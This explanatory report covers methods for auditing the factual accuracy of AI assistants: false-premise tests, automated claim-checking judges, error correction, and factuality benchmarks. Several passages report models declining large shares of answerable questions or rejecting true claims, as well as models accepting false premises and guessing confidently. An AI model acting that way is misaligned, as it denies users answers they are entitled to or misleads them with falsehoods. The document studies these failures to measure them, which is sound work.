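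Four systems that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions fell to 19–70%. The researchers also checked whether each system pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

| | Correct final answer | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at noticing false details but came second on accuracy. Claude noticed the false detail in at least 32 questions that it then got wrong. Some of those answers might still have been useful in conversation. For example, explaining who really produced the 53% figure would have helped the user, even if the assistant then chose 53% and was marked wrong.

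On at least 11 questions, Grok gave the correct answer without detecting the false detail. Suzgun and colleagues think its search tool often found the right facts anyway. But the correct answer was to abstain, so Grok may sometimes have chosen "insufficient information" only because it found nothing that matched.

The test therefore shows that false details often mislead these systems, but it shows less clearly how much accuracy falls as a result. The ordinary questions always had an answer among their five options, so some of the fall may reflect a tendency to pick an answer rather than abstain. Adding the sixth option to the ordinary questions would have shown how much. The share of false details that a system noticed is probably more useful to users, if the system gives the warning in its answer and not just in hidden reasoning. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, which is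 a serious weakness however the answers are scored.

### How to report the results

A single failure rate can describe very different assistants. In this invented example, all three repeat false claims in 35% of responses.

| | Neutral prompts | Leading prompts | Malicious prompts | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5% | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Assistant B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 4% |
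| Assistant C | 5% | 20% | 80% | 30% |

Assistant A is easy to misuse but rarely misleads people who ask honest questions, whereas Assistant B often misleads them. Auditors should therefore publish results for each prompt style and count refusals and hedged answers separately, so that readers can apply their own definition of failure.

The last column requires a control set of neutral questions about true claims. Without one, an assistant that called every surprising story false would get a perfect score. Assistant C scores the same as A on false claims but would tell users that nearly a third of the true stories are false.

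As a control, *Beyond Belief* (2026) had three language models rate the credibility of 490 false claims and 466 credible news items, then compared the average ratings for the two groups. The groups also differed in format and source, so the models could have relied partly on style. Removing quotations, attributions and the names of prominent American politicians from the false claims barely changed the gap between the averages.

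An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing true stories that match the false ones in week, subject and approximate amount of coverage, and by wording questions about both in the same way. Some of the leading prompts should also be worded as if a true story were false, for instance by asking why anyone invented it.

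## Checking answers claim by claim with automated judges

Tests built around known falsehoods or prepared answers catch only the errors their designers anticipated. A long answer can contain other mistakes, and finding them requires checking every claim it makes. This is slow for people to do, so researchers increasingly use automated judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models.

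### From a response to a score

Suppose an assistant writes: "The town's footbridge reopened in May 2026. It cost £3 million to rebuild and is a lovely place for a walk." Most systems process such a response in five steps:

1. A language model splits it into separate claims and rewrites them to make sense alone, so "It cost £3 million" becomes "The town's footbridge cost £3 million to rebuild".
2. The model drops anything nobody could check, such as the remark about the walk.
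3. Software searches for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. The judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Software combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for claim-by-claim checking in *FActScore*. They asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, for biographies of 183 people, then split the answers into "atomic facts", or single pieces of information. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Freelancers checked each fact against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in an InstructGPT biography, 58.3% in a ChatGPT biography and 71.5% in one by Perplexity, the only system of the three that could search the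 web. These averages excluded refusals, which probably made ChatGPT look better, since it declined 14% of the requests.

The team also built an automated version that estimated these scores with an error below 2%. But its verdicts on individual claims are much less dependable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that its verdicts matched the majority view of three people who could use the whole internet on only 70% of 786 claims. One reason is that FActScore checked claims against a single Wikipedia page. It rejected a true claim about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page for the actor Lanny Flaherty didn't mention the director. An automated score can get an average right while misjudging many claims, because wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected claims cancel out.

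In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims using Google instead of Wikipedia. SAFE also rewrites vague claims, discards irrelevant ones and by default searches five times per claim. It agreed with the three people on 84% of the same claims, but took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response, compared with 40 seconds and two cents for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues' own system, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed with them on 89%.

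SAFE's weakness is that it is built to check everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and human raters preferred its lists 93% of the time. Newer systems are mostly designed for speed. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, VeriFastScore, that extracts and verifies all of a response's claims in roughly a single pass.

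The share of supported claims rewards an assistant for saying very little. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a measure of how much the response tells the user. If *P* is the share of claims supported, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K* (with a maximum of 1), the score is

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With a target of 20 supported claims, a response that makes five claims, all supported, scores 40%, while a response that makes 30 claims, ten of them unsupported, scores 80%. That ranking may be sensible for judging how informative the responses are, but an auditor measuring how often users read something false would reverse it.

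### How the rules change the score

Splitting a response into claims is probably the easiest step to get right. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims, and all but one accurately reflected the original response. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But there are many accurate ways to split a response. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The differences matter most when a list repeats a fact, because the score then counts it several times, as *MedScore* (2025) points out.

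The rule for verdicts has a much larger effect. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and didn't settle the other 42%. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported, so its rule gives a failure rate of 45%. An auditor who counted only contradicted claims would report 3% from the same evidence. The true error rate is probably in between, because some unsettled claims are false and others are true but obscure.

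Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked. Removing claims that were true but irrelevant to the question lowered that share by another 4 to 15 points, depending on the task. Each of these changes to the checking affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

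Two people also checked 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Rejecting a claim is harder because the judge has to distinguish a false claim from one whose evidence it failed to find.

### NewsBench

The largest use of this method on news is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which the American company Forum AI published in May 2026. *NewsBench* put 3,135 prompts to Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through the developers' APIs instead of their apps, with web search available and high reasoning settings.

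About 48% of the prompts came from sites where people discuss politics, such as Reddit. Experts wrote 24%, many of them to expose rare failures, and the remaining 28% were synthetic. This mix is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how assistants perform in ordinary use.

Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former officials set the standards for judging responses. Specialists then applied them to sample material, and the senior experts settled disagreements. The company used the resulting labels to adjust the instructions for its automated judges, and tested the judges on material it had held back.

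| | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge matched the experts' final label |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 79% |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 97% |
| Factual claims | 0.39 | 74% |
| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 86% |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 78% |

The experts agreed least about facts. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly experts applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could know the same facts and still disagree about whether they justify the word "most". Deciding whether a source is a think tank or a newspaper leaves less room for interpretation.

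The factuality judge's 74% is also weaker than it looks. About a fifth of the claims in its test were false, so a judge that accepted every claim without checking it would have matched about 80% of the labels.

Forum AI promotes its proprietary technology as a way to evaluate AI at scale, so it benefits if chatbots seem unreliable and its judges seem good at showing it. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, according to NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* refers to 12,542 "expert-judged responses", although software judged them. It also claims that the company's judges reached 86% agreement with the experts, which is true of the neutrality judge but not the factuality judge.

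The announcement's opening figure is a 90% chance that an answer about the midterm elections is materially flawed, which counts partisan lean and poor sources as well as factual errors. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers, so the judges must have found no false claim in most of the flawed answers.

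Some of the errors that Forum AI describes are serious. For example, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Others are minor, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. The headline rates count both kinds equally.

### Claims or responses

NewsBench reports error rates for claims and for responses, and the two put Claude and Grok in a different order.

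| | Claims per response | False claims | Responses with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

A larger share of Claude's claims were false, but slightly more of Grok's responses contained a false claim. Grok made about two more claims per response, which gave it more chances to be wrong, but this only partly explains the reversal. Multiplying claims per response by error rate gives about 0.73 false claims per response for Claude and 0.69 for Grok, so if both had spread their errors in the same way, more of Claude's responses should still have contained a false claim. Claude's errors were probably more concentrated, with several in some responses and none in others. They may also have fallen more often in short responses, which would raise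 Claude's error rate because NewsBench averages the error rates of individual responses, so one false claim out of five counts for more than one out of 30.

The gap in the last column could be due to chance. If the two sets of responses were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 4.2 points. Grok and Gemini show more clearly how much it matters whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Grok's error rate per claim was about a fifth higher than Gemini's, but it made two-thirds more claims, so its error rate per response was nearly three-quarters higher.

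Counting claims doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100-word biographies, the evidence supported 94.5% of the claims, compared with 90.5% for 500-word biographies. Their experiments suggest that the model used its most reliable knowledge first and then had to draw on less reliable knowledge. An assistant may therefore have a higher error rate per claim when it writes longer answers.

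The judge's mistakes also have a larger effect when whole responses are scored instead of individual claims. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, an entirely accurate response of 19 claims would have a 17% chance of failing, and one of 11 or 12 claims would have about an 11% chance.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the result with a simple formula. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of true claims it accepts.

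The judge's flags consist of the false claims it caught and the true claims it wrongly rejected:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of claims as false. The actual share of false claims is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 14%. Out of 1,000 claims, 143 would be false, and the judge would flag 114 of them. It would also flag 86 of the 857 true claims, for a total of 200.

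With this judge, the raw rate is too high when fewer than a third of claims are false and too low when more are. This shrinks the differences between assistants, so a true gap of ten points would appear as seven.

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, because the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have checked. If people had checked 100 false and 100 true claims, the 95% interval around the 14% would run from roughly 6% to 22%. Having the judge mark a million claims instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the interval.

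If people instead checked 200 randomly chosen claims themselves, the interval for the share of false claims would be about 9% to 19%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot responses and similarly found that, for the same number of human labels, people alone would have given a more precise estimate than any of the judges. A judge did better on an easier task. An auditor who needs only one overall error rate may therefore be better off without a judge, but a judge can still cover thousands of questions and find errors for people to examine.

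The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every assistant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can make a comparison worse if that assumption is wrong. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of claims wrong. The judge catches 80% of the errors from each, but it accepts 95% of the first assistant's true claims and only 90% of the second's, perhaps because the second words them less clearly. The raw error rates would be 12.5% and 17%. Correcting both with an average specificity of 92.5% gives about 7% and 13%, so the gap, which should be zero, grows from 4.5 points to about six.

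In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model and 1.09 for another. A total of 1 means the judge is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with one model's figures can reverse which appears more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model before comparing the models.

This is a particular concern for NewsBench because its factuality judge uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model by a wide margin. The judge can search the web, which should help it catch errors that GPT-5.5 made from memory. But if it relies on the same unreliable pages as GPT-5.5 or misinterprets evidence in the same way, it will miss some of GPT-5.5's errors while catching other models'. The paper's accuracy figures for the judge combine all the models, so they can't show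 whether this happened.

### Applying the correction to NewsBench

Wilde and colleagues don't state the factuality judge's sensitivity and specificity directly, but their averages are enough to calculate both. The simple average of the two is 0.75. The average weighted by the number of claims of each kind is 0.74, and 20% of the claims in the test were false:

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = 0.75

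0.2 × sensitivity + 0.8 × specificity = 0.74

Solving these gives a specificity of about 0.73 and a sensitivity of about 0.77. Because the published figures are rounded, the specificity could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.75. The paper's other averages fit slightly better if 24% of the claims were false, but the specificity would still be 0.73.

A judge with a specificity of 0.73 would flag about 27% of a perfect assistant's claims as false, yet the published error rates are all below 5%. Putting Claude's 4.30% into the formula gives an impossible true error rate of −45%.

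The judge must therefore have performed very differently in the main audit. It flagged only 4.3% of Claude's claims there, so it must have accepted at least 95.7% of the true ones. The true claims in the test were probably much harder to judge than ordinary ones, unless the company changed the judge between the test and the audit. The high proportion of false claims in the test can't explain the difference by itself, because specificity is measured only on true claims.

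Wilde and colleagues say they used stratified sampling to make 20% of the test claims false, but they don't say how they identified likely false claims before the experts labeled them. They may have deliberately included many claims that the judge had already flagged. This would also have brought in many of the judge's false alarms and made its specificity look far worse than it was in ordinary use.

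The experts' labels may also have been too lenient. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had marked true, and found that 60% of the flags were either correct or raised a real ambiguity. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a different task. Human reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found no clear mistakes by the judge.

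But under NewsBench's own standard, experts should mark ambiguous claims as true, so a judge that flags them isn't following it. Even if all of those 60% were false, the specificity would rise only to about 0.87, and the judge would still flag about 13% of true claims, far more than is consistent with the published rates. The review also covered only flagged claims, so, like the EBU and BBC's checks, it couldn't find missed errors.

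To avoid these problems, an auditor can validate the judge on a random sample of the claims it marked in the audit itself. If 4% of claims were false, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 12 false ones, too few to measure sensitivity well. As with double coding, the auditor can sample more efficiently by drawing separate random samples of flagged and accepted claims and weighting the results.

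Suppose a judge flags 4% of claims as false. People check 150 of the flagged claims and find that 60% are false, then check 450 of the accepted claims and find that 2% are false. The estimated share of all claims that are false is 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 2%, or 4.3%, and the judge missed nearly half of those false claims. An audit that compares assistants needs a separate human-checked sample for each one.

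If Forum AI's test used a random sample of the audited claims, its figures would imply that 7% to 9% of the claims the judge accepted were false. Since the judge accepted about 97% of all claims in the audit, around 8% to 10% of claims would be false overall, roughly three times the published average. This estimate isn't reliable either, because the test may not have used such a sample. NewsBench's rates could be too high or too low, and only labels from a random sample of the audited claims would show which.

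### Why agreement among judges isn't accuracy

Some auditors use several judges and treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a claim against evidence. One hundred people had labeled each item.

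When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of people 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Because the models' errors overlapped so much, Kohli calculates that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

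Choosing better models from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models gave the panel more independent information, but a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three strong models (93.3%).

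The three judges in the same-day news study gave nearly the same marks. This is therefore good evidence that replacing one judge with another would have changed few marks, but weaker evidence that the marks were correct.

Letting judges discuss their differences doesn't necessarily help either. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of AI coders label texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate the cases they disagreed on. Intense debates that ended without agreement were associated with higher accuracy, so an auditor who kept only the resolved cases could be discarding some of the coders' better work.

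In *TACT*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) had three AI models from different companies code 256 online discussions about a programming assistant. The models agreed well with each other, with a median alpha between 0.77 and 0.87. But compared with labels that other researchers had assigned years earlier, their codes scored only 0.71 to 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed codes and wrongly added ones. The models did better against the team's own coding of a separate sample, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.85.

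The two comparisons with people probably differ because the team had approved the models' codebook, while the earlier researchers had used their own. Choudhuri and colleagues drew their sample at random and coded it without seeing the models' answers, so those answers couldn't influence their coding. An accuracy audit could test its judge the same way, provided the human coders look up the evidence themselves.

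## Machine-learning factuality benchmarks

Developers test a model repeatedly while they build it and can't ask a panel of journalists to mark every version, so they rely mostly on factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but many test a model without the search tool its users would have. A model that fails a quarter of a benchmark's questions may therefore get nearly all of them right as part of an assistant that can search.

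### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, after leading models had mastered the older tests of general knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short-answer questions on subjects from history to television. GPT-4o and Claude each got fewer than half of them right, partly because OpenAI had deliberately chosen questions that were difficult for GPT-4.

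A judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the tested model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right.

A year later, Google researchers published *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a smaller, cleaner version that kept 1,000 of the questions. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and many others that shared a source page. The researchers also dropped 809 questions because their source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers. Many news sites do this, so the cut probably made the benchmark less relevant to news.

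Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in September 2025, answering 55.3% of questions correctly. By late 2026, Epoch AI, an independent research group, had recorded a best score of 94%. Epoch AI now tells models to guess if they are unsure, but this explains very little of the rise, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already attempted 98.9% of the questions.

### The FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite separately tests how well a model remembers facts, finds them, reports them faithfully and answers questions about images. A single score can't show how well a model does each of these. The following details and scores for 15 models come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

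| Test | Size | Source of questions | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric (from memory) | 2,104 | Facts that many users look up | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% |
| Search | 1,884 | 328 by hired writers, the rest generated from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% |
| Grounding (in a supplied document) | 860 public, plus a private set | Requests that hired writers made about documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% |

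In the memory and search tests, a judge model compares a short answer with an answer key. The grounding test builds on *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests long responses against a document in the prompt. Two judges check whether the document supports every claim, not whether the claims are true, and one unsupported claim fails the whole response. They also fail responses too vague to be useful, such as a summary of a report on wind energy that mentions only "some challenges".

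The tests need separate scores because models can rank differently on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4.5 Opus by about 33 points from memory, but Claude won by nine points with search. The memory test would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing between them for use with search. The overall FACTS Score, which is 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, averages all four tests. It can be used to rank models, but subtracting it from 100 doesn't give an error rate for any task people use them for.

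Google made the suite, and a Gemini model came first in all four tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used search to draft the answer key for the memory test, and it graded the responses. However, three people checked each answer, and the rankings stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues added judges from OpenAI and xAI. The team's filtering may also have made the search questions harder for Gemini than for its rivals.

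### Whether to reward guessing

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions right | 60% | 55% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 60% | 69% |
| One point per right answer, minus one per wrong answer | 20 | 50 |

Model A scores higher if only right answers count, but Model B scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than one-seventh of a point. With a one-point penalty, Model B leads by 30 points.

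In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 got only 19.2% of questions right, ranking ninth among 13 models, because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Subtracting each model's wrong answers from its score would move Claude Opus 4 up to fourth.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *x* points, and a model has a probability *q* of guessing correctly, the expected gain from guessing is *q* − *x*(1 − *q*). With no penalty, this is positive for any guess with a chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, it is positive only if *q* is above 50%, and with a three-point penalty, only if *q* is above 75%. F1 falls between no penalty and a one-point penalty. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts, so a guess raises the expected score if *q* is more than half of the model's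 current score. For example, a model with an F1 of 60% should guess whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmark incentives help explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument as being that most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. The scoring arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. A model also has to be able to tell when it doesn't know something, and a different scoring rule can't guarantee that it will learn to.

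Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

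Partly right answers and refusals score zero. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores have since risen, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

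Most of that gain seems to come from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right, so a score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the benchmark have different questions, but it doesn't show that the leading model has become better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

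Artificial Analysis publishes this figure separately as the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, ranks third. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well on this measure by declining nearly all of them, so the rate means little without the share of correct answers.

*SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of that benchmark, describes the opposite approach. Since August 2026, Epoch's prompt has stated that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With it, the average share of questions declined by the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes it easier to compare models' factual knowledge. But ordinary users give neither instruction,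 so neither benchmark measures how often an assistant would decline their questions.

Developers now have more reason to care about wrong answers. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. With those weights, Model A would get 6.0 points and Model B 9.9.

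### Wrong answer keys

After making earlier cuts, Haas and colleagues checked the answers to SimpleQA's remaining 1,218 questions. They dropped 145 questions (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or sources disagreed, and corrected others where they could. Some of the discarded answers may have been correct. The cleaning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0% to 58.4% without any change to the model.

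Part of that rise came from accepting a range of numbers. On a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, for example, the original judge marked 2,111,532 wrong because the answer key listed 2,111,578.

Cheng and colleagues had three people check each question in the memory and search tests of the FACTS benchmark. In the memory test, the checkers also had to correct or discard any question whose answer was in dispute. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the kind of question that news audits often depend on.

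### Leaked questions and saturation

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model with a search tool may also find them during the test. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen SimpleQA Verified.

The usual remedy is to keep some questions private. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 FACTS questions and left the private ones with Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns. Kaggle runs the tests, so developers never need to see the private questions.

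Private questions also make leaks easier to detect, because a model that had memorized the public questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two sets and found an average difference of 0.2 points. That is good evidence against widespread leaks, though an average could hide one or two contaminated models.

Saturation is harder to avoid. A model that scores 94% on SimpleQA Verified has 60 questions left to get right, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. A two-point gap between leading models is a difference of 20 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis responded by removing questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed, so a chart that joined the old and new scores would wrongly suggest that the models had become less accurate.

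### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Benchmark designers often keep a test difficult by discarding questions that existing models can answer. Suppose two models can each answer half of 1,000 questions, but different halves. If a designer kept only the questions that the first model failed, the first would score zero and the second 100%, even though each could answer 500 of the original questions. The sets of questions that real models can answer overlap far more, so the effect is smaller, but it can still distort a ranking.

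Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Of the 13 models they tested, only GPT-4o and two successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored significantly lower on the new version than on the original. Their scores fell by 3.5 to 4.4 points, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly.

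FACTS may have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, and that model then came last of 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was second on the memory test, came 13th. The two models may have been worse at using search, but the filtering probably also lowered their scores.

For the memory test, the team avoided this by filtering questions with five open-weight models (which anyone can download), none of which were among the 15 it ranked. That makes the comparison fairer. But the benchmark still contains only questions that all five failed, so readers can infer little from Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% about how often it would be wrong on an ordinary question.

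### What the questions leave out

Questions with short answers are easy to mark, but assistants usually write more than a name or a date. OpenAI's researchers left open whether models that improve on short answers also improve on long ones. Haas and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore everything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the answer key. An assistant could therefore get full marks for correctly naming the university where the biologist David Hibbett studied, even if it invented the rest of his career.

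Benchmarks also need answers that will stay correct. In the FACTS search test, three people judged whether each answer was likely to change within five years, and the team removed the question if any of them thought so. This rules out most developing stories, where the EBU and BBC found that assistants tend to do worse.

The sample questions for SimpleQA Verified, FACTS and AA-Omniscience are all in English, even when they concern places such as Algeria or Malawi. A good score in English may not predict accuracy for someone asking in Hindi. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, systems scored about ten points lower in Hindi than in the other languages. Artificial Analysis runs a multilingual benchmark, Global-MMLU-Lite, but it tests general knowledge and reasoning, not how well an assistant finds local news.

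For an audit, search is usually the most important feature missing from these benchmarks. Haas and colleagues report that models score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools, and warn against using the benchmark to test anything except memory. FACTS tests search, but gives every model the same search engine, Brave. This is the right choice for comparing models, but the results are a poor measure of products, because companies use their own search tools.

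### What benchmarks do well

A benchmark can detect small changes that a panel of journalists would miss. The FACTS memory test has about 2,000 questions, so its scores have margins of error of around two points. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on several models and found so little variation that they now run it only once. If a new version of a model scores five points higher under the same conditions, it has very probably improved at that task.

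Open scoring also lets outsiders find mistakes. Google's researchers could find the 119 Colombian questions only because OpenAI had published the whole set. Epoch AI can rerun SimpleQA Verified with a different prompt, publish its code and show how much the prompt matters. Rerunning the EBU and BBC's study would require recruiting hundreds of journalists.

### The test of Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 the *New York Times* published an audit of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, which it had commissioned from the AI start-up Oumi. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Star's reprint of the article, reports that Oumi used the SimpleQA benchmark to analyze 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

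*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how software typed each question into Google, captured the overview and collected the passages it cited. One language model compared the answer with SimpleQA's answer key, and another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi sells tools for building such models, so the study also advertised those tools.

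Some of the errors were clear. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of its three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the hall's list of members, which included him.

The results on sources are weaker than the article suggests. The *Times* reported that 37% of correct answers were not fully supported by their sources in October, rising to 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these figures come from the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. The percentages are also shares of all 158 overviews, and would be about 42% and 60% if only the correct ones were counted. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but those 158 questions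 may not be typical of the whole set.

A larger analysis of the February round covered 1,609 overviews. In 39%, the answer was correct and the cited passages supported every claim. In another 52%, the answer was correct but at least one claim lacked that support. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so some of those claims may have had support elsewhere on the cited page. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may have used other text.

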